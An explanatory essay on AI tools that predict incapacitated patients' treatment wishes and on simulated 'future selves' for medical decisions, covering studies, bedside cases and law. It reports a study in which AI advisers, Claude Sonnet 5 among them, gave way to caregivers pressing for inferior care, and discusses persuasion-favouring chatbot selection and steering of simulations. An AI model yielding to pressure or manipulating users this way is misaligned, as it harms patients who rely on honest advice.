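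Nine of ACPAgent's 15 participants revised at least one of their initial preferences within a single session. They mostly kept their favourite activities and changed their goals of care or how much pain and cost they would accept. One woman cut both of her tolerance ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about a long stay in a nursing home. Some revisions were attempts to steer the agent, and others came from people thinking about the subject properly for the first time. Neither kind is the same as a seriously ill person changing her mind, but they suggest that a person's first answers should not be kept unchanged for ten years.

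A program could ask patients about their preferences again every year and after every new diagnosis. One participant in the ACPAgent study liked the idea of a "buddy" that would keep up with her changing priorities, but she also worried about letting it keep learning and liked the fixed wording of a legal document. If the program updates itself without asking her, she can't know which preferences it would express on her behalf.

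### The model's own values

When a model lacks enough data about a patient, it may rely on leanings about medical choices from its original training. These leanings can strongly affect a simulation. In the simulation studies, simulations built from demographic facts resembled the generic simulation more than they resembled the person.

In medicine, those leanings may concern how much treatment is worthwhile and who should get it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested several language models on invented cases about rare diseases and found that they tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. GPT-4.1 generated the cases, and the researchers have not yet compared the models' choices with those of clinical ethicists, so the study doesn't establish that the models were wrong.

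A concern for fairness would be a serious fault in a patient model, although it is a respectable position in a debate about health budgets. If a family asked whether their father would have wanted an expensive treatment, and his data contained nothing about money, the model might predict that he would have given it up for the sake of others. His children could easily believe this, especially if he was generous.

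A symposium on AI in healthcare has proposed "Values In the Model" labels that would disclose the clinical values built into an AI system's recommendations. Basu (2026) points out that nobody had the data to fill in such labels or had measured how clinical models respond when patients state what they value. Basu measured those responses in four families of models, using cases derived from 98,759 Medicaid records.

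That kind of label would help a doctor who wants advice, but a family would learn more if the hospital compared the model's answers with and without their relative's data. If both answers are "refuse", the prediction may still be correct, but her data did not change it.

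## The Harborview project and the use of predictions at the bedside

Harborview Medical Center in Seattle treats many of the worst injuries in the north-western United States, and its patients often arrive unable to speak for themselves. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist whom the University of Washington lists as a research fellow at the hospital, studies what he calls AI surrogates. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) describes programs that would learn from health records, earlier treatment choices, doctors' notes, wearable devices and recorded conversations to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. His term covers both the PPP and the P4.

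Ahmad wrote in October 2025 that no hospital had put such a program into clinical use, because of its ethical and technical limits. That still appears to be true in December 2026. Ahmad (2026), in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law*, calls the programs technically feasible and actively debated. Neither paper reports a test on patients. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), two webinars in October, covered software that picks out patients for palliative care and tools that talk to patients. Its announcement doesn't mention predicting an unconscious patient's wishes. Ahmad writes that hospitals should not use AI surrogates if the evidence shows them to be unsafe or incompatible with human dignity.

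### What old records can teach a program

A hospital would probably start with the records of former patients, since this puts nobody at risk. Researchers could hide the last decision each patient made while still able to speak, have the program predict it, and compare the prediction with the actual decision. A US ethics board can usually waive consent for such a study. If a study showed predictions to families making real decisions, the board would want to know how the researchers planned to protect both the patients and their relatives.

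Old records also contain decisions that patients didn't make. A relative or doctor often decides on a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. Ahmad adds that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have a DNR order, which reflects both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A program trained on these records might learn that being Black predicts wanting CPR. Forcing it to recommend DNR orders equally often for every group would erase real differences along with the effects of mistrust. Ahmad wants audits that separate the two, which will be hard because records seldom show why someone declined a DNR order.

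He also thinks that a program's two kinds of mistake should not count equally. If it wrongly recommends a DNR order, the patient may die against her will. If it wrongly recommends CPR, her doctors and family can still reconsider afterwards. He therefore proposes penalising wrong DNR recommendations more heavily in training. Suppose that a wrong DNR order is *k* times as bad as unwanted CPR, and that the program puts the probability that the patient would refuse CPR at *p*. A DNR order then carries an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and CPR carries an expected harm of *p*. The program should recommend the order only if

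*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. If a wrong DNR order is four times as bad, the program needs more than 80%, and if it is nine times as bad, more than 90%.

Someone has to choose *k*, and different patients would choose different values. A woman who fears dying slowly on machines might consider unwanted CPR the worse mistake and set *k* below 1. Ahmad suggests that every model come with a "Moral Assumption Statement" documenting such trade-offs. A family could then see which value the hospital used, even if the patient would have chosen another.

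### Recommendations from written values

Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, gave a language model a description of the patient's values and asked it to apply them, an easier task than prediction. They invented 50 incapacitated patients, each facing an imminent decision in intensive care, and created five value profiles for each one. The profiles were numerical rankings, questionnaires answered in words, or free-text narratives. The model had to identify the treatment under discussion and then make a recommendation. Three experts judged the results.

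The model identified the right treatment in 44 of the 50 scenarios. The experts gave its recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The six failures would be alarming on a ward, but a doctor could avoid them by typing in the name of the treatment. The score for values is more of a problem, because the point of the exercise was to follow the patient's values, which the model had been given.

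Scores were highest when the profile was a short free-text narrative. A paragraph in the patient's own words may be more useful than a page of ratings, and it takes almost no effort to collect. But Nolan and colleagues invented both the patients and their values, so the study can't show whether a real person's paragraph would reflect what she would choose.

### A daughter against a program

Suppose Ruth, who is 78, has spent twelve days on a ventilator with severe pneumonia. To keep her on it, surgeons would have to cut an opening in her windpipe for the breathing tube, and her doctors think she has perhaps one chance in four of living at home again. She left no advance directive. Her only child, Nina, is sure her mother would want to continue. The hospital has a program that was right 80% of the time in tests, and it predicts that Ruth would refuse.

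The 80% takes no account of what Nina thinks. One way to combine the two is to start from even odds, assume that Nina is as accurate as the average relative (68%), and assume that she and the program make their mistakes independently and recognise both answers equally well. The odds that Ruth would refuse are then

(0.80 / 0.20) / (0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 1.9

or a probability of about 65%. If Nina had agreed with the program, the same method would give 89%. If the program were right only 70% of the time, roughly what the best Swiss model managed, her disagreement would bring the probability down to 52%.

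Whether 65% is enough to stop treatment depends on *k*. Even if two teams agreed about what Ruth probably wanted, one that thought the two mistakes equally bad would stop, while one that thought a wrongful death four times as bad would continue.

The calculation treats Nina as an average relative, but she may be much better than average at predicting her mother's wishes. If Ruth told her in March that she would put up with anything to see her great-grandchild, Nina's evidence should outweigh the program's. The independence assumption could also fail, for instance if the developers had trained the program on Nina's answers about her mother, which is how one version of the P4 would work. At the bedside, the doctor and Nina will see "80%" on a screen and won't work out the odds.

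### The pull of a number

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that families and doctors will treat a direct, quantitative "answer" to a painful question as decisive. The tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence is called automation bias and is well documented in medicine.

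*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because no real product was involved, these figures don't give an error rate for ordinary practice, but they show that expertise only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions.

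*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved without help. Other research it covers found that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. These findings are worrying in Ruth's case because no test can show what she would have chosen, whereas a radiologist can order a biopsy to check a diagnosis.

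Some evidence, however, suggests that people don't simply follow a model's output. In a randomized trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and the researchers conclude that the physicians weren't simply adopting its output. But those physicians could talk to the patient and overrule the chatbot when it was wrong. Relatives in the P4-DT test also hardly improved when they saw the model's predictions, so they can't have followed them closely.

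Relatives may resist the program's prediction because they have their own convictions about the patient. Nina, for example, has known Ruth all her life. A doctor who has only met Ruth unconscious has no opinion to weigh against the prediction, and is probably more likely to rely on it.

### What Nina now has to prove

Nina's statement that her mother would want to go on would usually be enough, but once the program has made its prediction, she has to explain why the 80% is wrong. Ahmad describes the same effect with software that estimates whether a patient being evaluated for brain death has any remaining awareness. Doctors can use their judgment about a vague doubt, but once the system has recorded a 13% probability, somebody may have to justify setting it aside.

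Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues think American courts make this worse by ranking substituted judgment above best interests. A medical team might feel bound by a prediction that looks like the purest form of substituted judgment. In their example, which reverses Ruth's, Ms. P's family doubts that dialysis would help her, but the program predicts that she would want it. Her children would have to work out how Facebook posts she wrote three years ago relate to her kidney failure, even though they may have watched her decline since then.

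The burden of giving reasons isn't always unfair. In the survey of nearly 6,000 Americans, respondents mostly overrode patients with dementia who had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment. Having to justify disagreeing with a prediction could stop a relative from doing the same and save a life. But the burden falls hardest on people who argue badly, such as a daughter who hasn't slept or doesn't speak the doctors' language well, and how well she argues has little to do with how well she knows her mother.

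Nina's best argument may be that people adapt. A physician interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) said that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect a "successful" program to reproduce people's mistaken forecasts about disability, since it learns from what they wrote while healthy. They are right, but advance directives have the same fault and doctors follow them, so this is an argument against treating earlier wishes as decisive, whether they come from a directive or a program.

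A hospital could record Nina's account before anyone looked at the prediction, and let her decide whether to look at it at all. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, found that surrogates liked the idea of a predictor but wanted to decide how it was used. But relatives who confuse their own wishes with the patient's could also turn the program down.

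### Who decided, and who saves money

A prediction that contradicts doctors can be useful even when it is wrong, because it can prompt them to find out more. The wrong prediction about Ruth, for example, might lead her doctors to go back to Nina, ask what her mother had said about depending on others, and so learn about the conversation in March. Critics overlook this when they argue that the program sidelines doctors if they follow it when it contradicts them, and adds nothing if they follow it only when it agrees. Researchers could count how often a disagreement leads doctors to learn something new, but so far nobody seems to have done so.

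Ahmad wants AI surrogates to be aids for the people deciding, with an ethics review whenever someone contests a prediction and a record of whether clinicians accepted, modified or rejected it. He points out that a program can't feel obligation or remorse. In his paper on Islamic law, he adds that Islamic ethics requires every morally significant act to be traceable to a responsible person. The guardian must also decide by what the law requires and what serves the patient's welfare, so even a perfect prediction of Ruth's preference wouldn't tell Nina what to do.

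With a record of who accepted what, the hospital's share of responsibility would be clear, but the record might not help Nina. Earp and colleagues hope that a prediction will relieve relatives of the feeling that everything depends on them. That relief is largely the same thing as the blurred responsibility that critics fear. If Nina gives in to the 80% prediction, she may be grateful for years that she didn't decide alone, or she may wonder whether the decision was hers.

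Hospitals can also have a financial interest in these predictions. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, generally pays hospitals a set amount for each stay, so a patient who spends months on a ventilator can cost a hospital more than Medicare pays. A program that predicted refusal slightly too often would save the hospital money, and no single family could prove the error. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), a pretest of an interview guide, identified cost pressure as one way AI could threaten physicians' autonomy, though most participants didn't fear losing it. Rid and Wendler's independent non-profit would help, as would publishing *k* and regularly testing the program for errors in one direction.

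### A program that gives way

If Nina could discuss her mother's case with the program, she might also persuade it to agree with her. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested how AI advisers respond to a caregiver who wants the wrong care. They built 450 cases about older adults, children and animals from clinical guidelines and reference works. One model played the doctor or vet, and another played the caregiver for up to five turns. In some conversations the caregiver only asked questions, and in others she pressed for care that the guidelines rated as worse.

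Claude Sonnet 5 initially gave appropriate advice in 88.7% of cases. When the caregiver stayed neutral, about 19% of those answers had become inappropriate by the fifth turn. When the caregiver pressed for inferior care, 42% had become inappropriate after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn. Across the models, pressing raised the failure rate by 10 to 51 percentage points over neutral conversation. When the caregiver stated no preference, their manner, such as showing fear or claiming authority, added only 2 to 7 points. In 112 cases about older people, it made no clear difference overall whether the patient or an adult child stated the preference, and the models often didn't ask what the patient wanted.

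Language models wrote the caregivers' messages and judged the answers, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also saw more failures under pressure. The study tested medical advice, not predictions of a patient's wishes. Still, if a chat-based predictor behaved the same way, its prediction for Ruth might depend on how long her daughter argued.

A program that ignored Nina completely would be no better, because she has evidence that it lacks. Hospital staff could ask the program a fixed set of questions and store the answers before the family sees them. If Nina then reported the March conversation, staff could add it as a dated fact and ask the questions again, but they wouldn't add her insistence.

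### What German doctors expect

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat patients like Ruth. The questionnaire asked them to imagine a program that predicts patients' preferences from medical records. The physicians were sceptical without rejecting the idea, and nearly all of them wrote comments on its opportunities and risks. These were the most common:

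| Hoped for | Physicians | Feared | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Over-reliance on the program | 55 |
| Help with the process | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

About three times as many physicians mentioned dehumanisation as mentioned mistakes. One feared that a colleague "ceases to think for themselves" once a program seems to be responsible. Another warned of discrimination against disabled people, because healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability that others live with happily. A third pointed out that irrational decisions can be legitimate. Physicians who cared most about understanding how a program reached its result were slightly less willing to accept it.

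Respondents preferred clinical ethics services to the program. In these services, trained colleagues help staff and families talk through a hard case. About 82% of respondents had access to one, and 92% of those without one wanted it. The comparison favours the services, since many respondents had used one and none had used the program, but it still helps show what they think is missing. One respondent valued ethics consultations because everyone stops to ask whether the treatment is any good and whether the patient wants it, a pause that a faster answer would remove.

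Doctors seem confident that they would stay in charge. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), most of the German general-practice trainees interviewed said that responsibility remained with the physician, but three described cases in which a language model's answer had nearly swayed them. Given the mammogram experiment, other trainees may have been influenced without noticing.

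### Asking people while they can answer

Ruth could probably have answered for herself on the day she came into hospital. Funer and Hempeler argue that wishes people state deliberately respect their autonomy better than even very accurate predictions, and that developers should put more effort into software that helps people state their wishes. They accept that predictors could help when no such statement exists. Studies they cite found that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when key decisions come up.

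Advance care planning has a weak record. In SUPPORT, an American trial of 4,804 seriously ill patients published in 1995, nurses gave doctors the patients' prognoses and encouraged conversations about what the patients wanted. This didn't improve doctors' knowledge of who wanted CPR or shorten the time patients spent on ventilators before death. A smaller Australian trial by Karen Detering and colleagues in 2010 had much better results. Trained staff talked with hospital patients aged 80 or over and their families, and recorded what they said. Among patients who died within six months, doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of 29 (86%) in this group, compared with 8 of 27 (30%) who received ordinary care.

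The Australian method depends on trained staff with time to talk, which most hospitals lack. An AI interviewer might hold these conversations instead, but an agreeable one could lead people who have never thought about ventilators towards whatever it suggests, so its questions need the same testing as a predictor's answers.

Asking patients can't help everyone. S, the 26-year-old whose heart stopped at home, had no reason to expect the question, and some people will refuse to think about it. But for someone like Ruth, an answer given in a twenty-minute conversation on admission would have had the authority of a decision, and Nina would have had her mother's words to rely on. The conversation would also have given any later program much better material than old emails. It seems sensible for hospitals to fund these conversations first.

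### What the law would require

In Washington, Harborview's state, a relative who decides for an incapacitated patient must first determine in good faith whether the patient would have consented. The relative may decide based on the patient's best interests only if that is impossible. If Ruth had three adult children, all who were available would have to agree. The statute gives software no authority, so Nina could treat a prediction as evidence, much like an old letter, but the hospital couldn't let the program consent in her place. The University of Michigan's *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care* notes that some states, including Michigan, have no law that automatically makes a relative the surrogate. In those states, a judge may have to appoint a guardian, and a guardian who had never met Ruth would have more use for a prediction than her daughter would.

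Courts may not give a prediction much weight. In 1990 the US Supreme Court let Missouri demand clear and convincing evidence that Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, would have refused tube feeding. It is doubtful that an 80% forecast would meet that standard. German law requires a patient's representative to look for concrete evidence of the patient's presumed wishes, such as earlier statements and religious or ethical convictions. Ruth's own messages might qualify, but a survey of people like her probably wouldn't. The representative also needs a court's approval to end life-sustaining treatment, unless the doctor agrees that the patient would have wanted it. The ethics committee of the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care has warned that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish, according to *A Relational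 Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026).

Rules on medical devices may apply too. American law defines a device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A program that predicts wishes doesn't obviously do either, so its developer could argue that the Food and Drug Administration has no power over it. If the agency disagreed, the developer might turn to an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for software that advises clinicians. It applies only if clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. A fine-tuned P4 would struggle to meet this condition because nobody can trace its answer to a source, while Marchegiani's retriever could meet it much more easily because it quotes the patient's own messages. The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients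 or relatives, so it wouldn't apply to a version that Nina used at home.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is similarly open to argument about a program's purpose. If a preference predictor counts as a device, Rule 11 would put it in the highest risk class when the treatment decisions it informs could cause death. The manufacturer would then need clinical evidence and approval from an outside body. A hospital that built a program only for its own patients could be exempt from many of these requirements if no equivalent product was on the market.

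A device that needs outside approval generally also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs and human overseers who are aware of automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Whatever the date, a manufacturer would have to show that its predictions were accurate, which it could do only with people who can still say what they want.

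## Simulated future selves for treatment choices

Many patients can state their wishes but still can't choose a treatment, because they can't picture life after it. Suppose Owen, a 58-year-old teacher, has throat cancer. Surgeons could remove his voice box, which his doctors think gives him the better chance of surviving, but he would breathe through an opening in his neck and have to learn to speak again in a different voice. Radiotherapy with chemotherapy would probably preserve his voice. A simulated future self would let Owen talk to a version of himself five years after each treatment and ask what a day in the classroom is like.

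Nobody appears to have tested simulated future selves with patients facing a real treatment decision. In the closest experiments, by the MIT Media Lab and its partners, participants thought about their lives in general, or about degrees, jobs and where to live.

### A future self from a form and a photograph

The MIT system is called Future You. Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, describe how a recent version builds its character:

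1. The user answers open questions about their life so far, including turning points and low points, and about the work, family, finances and way of life they hope to have in 30 years.
2. The user uploads a photograph, and an image model from Google adds wrinkles and grey hair.
3. Claude 4, a language model from Anthropic, turns the answers into "future memories", stories that the older self tells in the first person.
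4. The user talks to the character by text, by voice or through an animated face, and the model draws on the invented memories to reply. The spoken versions use a clone of the user's own voice.

In the developers' example, a user who hopes to teach high-school biology in Boston gets a simulated older self who remembers helping a struggling student to pass. The model's main evidence about the future is the user's hopes, so the older self remembers them coming true. This suits the developers' aim of strengthening future self-continuity, the feeling of being connected to the person one will become. Earlier research links this feeling to better financial decisions and better health.

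For Owen it would be a serious defect. He would write that he hopes to return to his classroom, and the character would tell him that he had returned. The spoken version would also describe life after the operation in his current voice, even though the operation would have taken that voice away.

Albrecht and colleagues randomly assigned 92 Americans aged 18 to 40 to four groups of 23. Three groups talked to their future selves for about seven to ten minutes, by text, by voice or through the animated face, and the fourth talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face. All three future-self groups ended with higher continuity scores than the control group, after adjustment for starting scores. The gains were 0.76 points for voice, 0.74 for the animated face and 0.60 for text. The three formats didn't differ detectably, though groups of 23 could easily be too small to show a small difference.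 The future-self groups did no better than the control group on hope and mood.

If a text chatbot has about the same effect as a talking face, a hospital could leave out the face and the cloned voice. But the format affected what people talked about. In the text group, 52.6% of messages were about careers and business. People who spoke to a face discussed the meaning of life and their hopes more often than people who typed (31.1% of messages compared with 18.7%).

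### Meeting the selves from rival paths

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Owen's situation by building a future self for each option. The researchers asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name an unsettled decision between two options, A and B. One group met a self, 30 years older, who had chosen A. Another met the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and also a self who had chosen option C, which the model generated from the person's stated goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering who loved teaching, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

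| Who they met | People | Change the researchers counted | Share | Share in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The self who chose A | 38 | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| The self who chose B | 39 | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both selves | 38 | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both selves and the self who chose C | 40 | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The evidence for the last two results is stronger. The paper reports p-values of 0.015 and 0.019, which match one-sided tests, and stricter two-sided tests on the same counts give about 0.03 for each. The evidence that meeting a single self pushes people towards that self's option is weaker. The paper reports p = 0.068 for option A, but the percentages imply 7 out of 38 people compared with 3 out of 37, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

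Of the people who met both selves, eight moved to A and five to B. They may have been thinking harder, or a vivid conversation may have unsettled them. They didn't report a larger fall in inner conflict about the decision than the control group did.

The result for option C is the most striking, because eight of 40 people took up an option they hadn't listed. But the researchers never suggested a third option to the control group, and no group read the suggestion as plain text, so the older face may have added nothing to the idea. A third option could still be valuable in medicine. Owen might not know that surgeons can sometimes remove only part of the voice box, but his doctor could tell him so in a sentence.

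Only six of the 192 life decisions concerned health, while 71 concerned education, 50 careers and 32 moving house or country. The researchers recorded which way people leaned straight after the conversation, but not what they went on to do. Those who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through.

The closest thing to a health trial is a proposal by Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues (2025), *Interacting with an AI-generated Future Self to Promote Healthy Food Choices*. They proposed to randomize 300 people to a version of Future You that discusses diet, an ordinary chatbot or no conversation. Everyone would then choose between money now and more money later, such as $15 today or $35 in 13 days, and between hypothetical snacks. The published paper contains no results. It cites an earlier study, conducted without AI, in which overweight women who imagined their own futures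 in detail ate about 400 fewer calories.

### Choosing who to become

The standard theory of rational choice tells Owen to pick the option with the highest expected value. For each option he multiplies the probability *p* of every outcome by the value *v* he places on it, and adds up the results:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

His doctors can estimate the probability of each outcome, but it is harder to know how he would value them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if nobody can know what the outcome is like without living it, and if living it may also change what the person values. Her best-known example is becoming a parent, but losing one's voice seems to qualify.

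Suppose 60 of every 100 patients like Owen would be alive five years after surgery, and 50 of every 100 after radiotherapy. Count death as 0 and life with his present voice as 80 out of 100. Today he dreads the operation and rates life after it at 40, so surgery scores 0.6 × 40 = 24 and radiotherapy scores 0.5 × 80 = 40. If he adapted to life after surgery, he might later rate it at 75, and surgery would score 0.6 × 75 = 45. The better choice therefore depends on whether his current or later rating is used.

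Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (2026) that simulation could help with such choices. The team includes Brian Earp, who led the P4 proposal. Their digital life model, which doesn't exist yet, would have three parts: a simulation of the person's mind, a model of their circumstances and of how people's lives tend to go, and a program that runs the two together hundreds of times. The user would get a few typical futures, each with a rough likelihood and a story told by the simulated self who lives it.

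They think this would improve on the usual sources of advice in three ways. The model would describe the individual patient rather than the average one, as statistics do. Its accounts would be written from the user's own point of view, unlike those of other people. It would also spell out how the user's values might change, so that the user could ask whether the change was acceptable. That question matters because a future self's contentment isn't always a reason to become that person. For example, the fact that someone may well end up delighted with a cult isn't a reason to join it. Register and colleagues suggest asking whether the new values would develop who one already is or break with it.

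They cite Park's simulations, which reached 85% normalized accuracy on survey questions, as evidence that such a model is feasible. That study tested whether a simulation could give the answers a person would give now. A digital life model would have to predict how those answers will change after an event the person has never been through, and none of the cited evidence tests that on real people. They also admit that a forecast can change what it predicts, since people may conform to it or rebel against it.

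Villiger (2026) had rejected the general idea five months earlier in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*. He argues that a program can learn values about a transformative outcome only from other people who went through it, so the values it predicts aren't the user's own. Values learned from the user's own data can't concern that outcome, because the user has never experienced it. Owen's emails, for example, might show how much he loves lecturing, but they contain nothing about living without his voice.

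Villiger then supposes that the forecast is accurate anyway. He imagines someone chatting with a "digital twin plus parenthood", a copy of themselves adjusted to show how having a child would change them. He doubts that this would make them feel any closer to their future self, because the copy has never had a child either. A real parent who used to be much like them would do at least as well. And no forecast can settle how to weigh present preferences against future ones. Owen's 24 and his 45 could both be correct, and he would still have to decide which one to go by.

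The dilemma seems less damaging in medicine than Villiger argues. Doctors routinely predict a patient's outcome from those of other patients, and Owen would learn something from how 20 teachers who had the operation now rate their lives, even though the ratings are not his own. The argument about the copy is harder to answer. Hospitals can often introduce a patient to someone who has lived through the same operation, and the patient can ask that person anything. A simulation might have an advantage where the condition is rare, or where only the patients who did well volunteer to talk. It would need good data on the patients who did not do well, which are usually the hardest to get.

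### Twins that forecast the body

A simulated future self is supposed to help with the values in the formula, while a digital twin of the body would help with the probabilities by showing how a treatment is likely to affect the individual patient.

Guerrero Quiñones and Puzio (2025), in *My digital twin is queer*, suggest that a trans person could try hormone therapy on a digital twin first and avoid some invasive examinations. They acknowledge that digital twins exist for hearts but not for whole bodies. Their longer article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Digital twins for trans people in healthcare* (2025), argues that a twin produces a particular body as well as representing the patient's, and that this shapes how patients understand themselves. Someone whose sense of their gender is still changing might start to measure themselves against a simulation based on older data.

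A second paper in the same journal proposes simulating the effects of hormones on body shape and emotional well-being, as well as the results of surgery. It warns that existing datasets often lack trans patients. Wesley J. Smith, a commentator at the Discovery Institute, a conservative American think tank, attacks this proposal on the institute's Humanize site. He sees it as a sign that medicine now serves personal desires as well as treating disease. He asks why society shouldn't also pay for such simulations for people who want to become disabled or grow a tail.

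Smith's objection is about the purpose of medicine, and it would apply to hormone treatment with or without a twin. For a patient who already has the choice, a good forecast could as easily lead to a decision against treatment as for it. The more pressing doubt is whether the forecast would be accurate. If the data include few trans patients, the twin's prediction of a body after two years of hormones would be based largely on other kinds of patient. The forecast of emotional well-being is even less reliable, because it predicts how someone will feel about a life they haven't lived, which is the problem Paul raises.

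Barnhart imagines a more frightening forecast for a patient with a raised genetic risk of Parkinson's disease. A program uses the patient's genome, medical history and breathing during sleep to build a twin of the brain. The program detects the disease, predicts that it will become severe in about ten years, and displays the future brain for the patient to explore. The patient might conclude that life with severe disease would lack dignity and plan an assisted death, perhaps using the twin to choose the date. Barnhart doesn't judge that decision. He wants hospitals to control how they present such forecasts, to warn patients of the emotional effect, and to offer counselling.

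Those safeguards are sensible, but they assume that the forecast is right. Checking a ten-year prediction would take ten years, and a patient who acted on it early would never find out whether it was right. The picture also shows only the state of the brain, not how the patient would feel about living with it, which healthy people tend to judge poorly.

There is little evidence for digital twins in current medicine. Two medical students at Baylor College of Medicine reviewed the research on spine twins and, as they report in Policywise's *The ethics of digital twins in spine care*, found none that had been shown to improve decisions or patients' results. Most of the models also didn't update themselves as the patient changed, which is supposed to be the defining feature of a twin. Winter and Chico (2023), in *Using the Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread, and Sustainability (NASSS)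 Framework*, note that researchers have built many heart models over 50 years but that few have reached the clinic. Burr, Qian, Winter and four others (2026), in their review *Realising the digital twin*, list the lack of evidence for the promised benefits among the main concerns about healthcare twins.

### A story and a percentage

The Baylor students give the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 17%. Despite its apparent precision, the estimate may be wrong at a different hospital or for patients who were rare in the training data. A hospital can check it by looking at 100 patients who were given that figure. If the estimate is accurate, about 17 of them should have had the complication.

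A conversation with a future self can't convey a 17% risk of a complication. If a program picked one future at random, 83% of patients would meet a self who had no complication. If it picked three, 57% (0.83³) would still never meet a self who did. If it always showed one good future and one bad one, the risk would look like 50%.

For Owen the problem is worse, because no future self can report from a future in which he has died. Surgery leaves ten more survivors in every hundred patients than radiotherapy, but he would meet only survivors, so his conversations would not show this advantage. He would, however, see the loss of his voice in every conversation about surgery. Even if each future self were perfectly accurate, meeting them would push him towards radiotherapy.

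The MIT systems lean towards optimism instead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues told the model to portray how each choice could turn out well, which is fairly harmless when someone is choosing between law school and medical school. A medical version would need to include future selves whose cancer came back, and it's not obvious that a frightened patient should have to talk to one.

Stories can help Owen imagine eating in a restaurant or calling a class to order after treatment. He can't get that from a percentage, and people often misread percentages. Register and colleagues want each story to come with a range of likelihoods. A doctor could also show Owen a hundred small human figures for each treatment, with the deaths marked, before he talks to anyone. But a story about his pupils getting used to his new voice would contain dozens of details that nobody could check, and he might remember them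 long after forgetting the figures.

### Who controls the future self

Matthias Braun, an ethicist whose work Barnhart draws on, proposes conditions under which a twin may legitimately represent a patient. He thinks of the twin as a surrogate for the person in a particular setting. It has to match the person closely enough for that setting, so a twin that guides heart surgery must be far more precise than one that guides an athlete's training. Patients should be able to find out what data and assumptions went into it and how others plan to use it, and they must be able to direct its use whether or not they own it. According to Barnhart, Braun favours dynamic consent, under which patients can change or withdraw permission as the twin's uses change. Braun warns that a simulation that acts in a patient's name may illegitimately replace the patient. Doctors might, for example, consult the twin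 instead of the patient.

These conditions fit a heart better than a future self, because doctors can compare a simulated heart with the real one, whereas the person Owen's future self is supposed to match doesn't exist yet. Control is also difficult. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend letting users correct or regenerate whatever feels inauthentic. That makes sense for mistakes about Owen's character or past. But if he could also delete the scene in which the cancer returns, the simulation would show a future that he liked more and that was less likely to happen. It would be better for him to control who sees the simulation, when it stops and when the hospital deletes it, but not the odds it uses.

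Other people may want to steer it as well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that has deals with certain employers and makes the future selves who work for them the most vivid. Users would believe they had decided for themselves, and the influence would be hard to notice because it came from a simulation with their own face and voice. A clinic that earns more from surgery than from radiotherapy could do the same without lying, by making one of Owen's two simulated selves more pleasant to talk to.

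Developers already look for persuasiveness. To choose a language model for Future You, Albrecht and colleagues had four models talk to five simulated users. Another model scored the conversations, and a higher score for persuasion counted in a model's favour. Among the real participants, those who found the conversation more persuasive also gained more in future self-continuity (a correlation of 0.39). Favouring persuasive models is arguably fine for a tool that encourages people to save for retirement, but a patient choosing between treatments needs a character he can easily disagree with.

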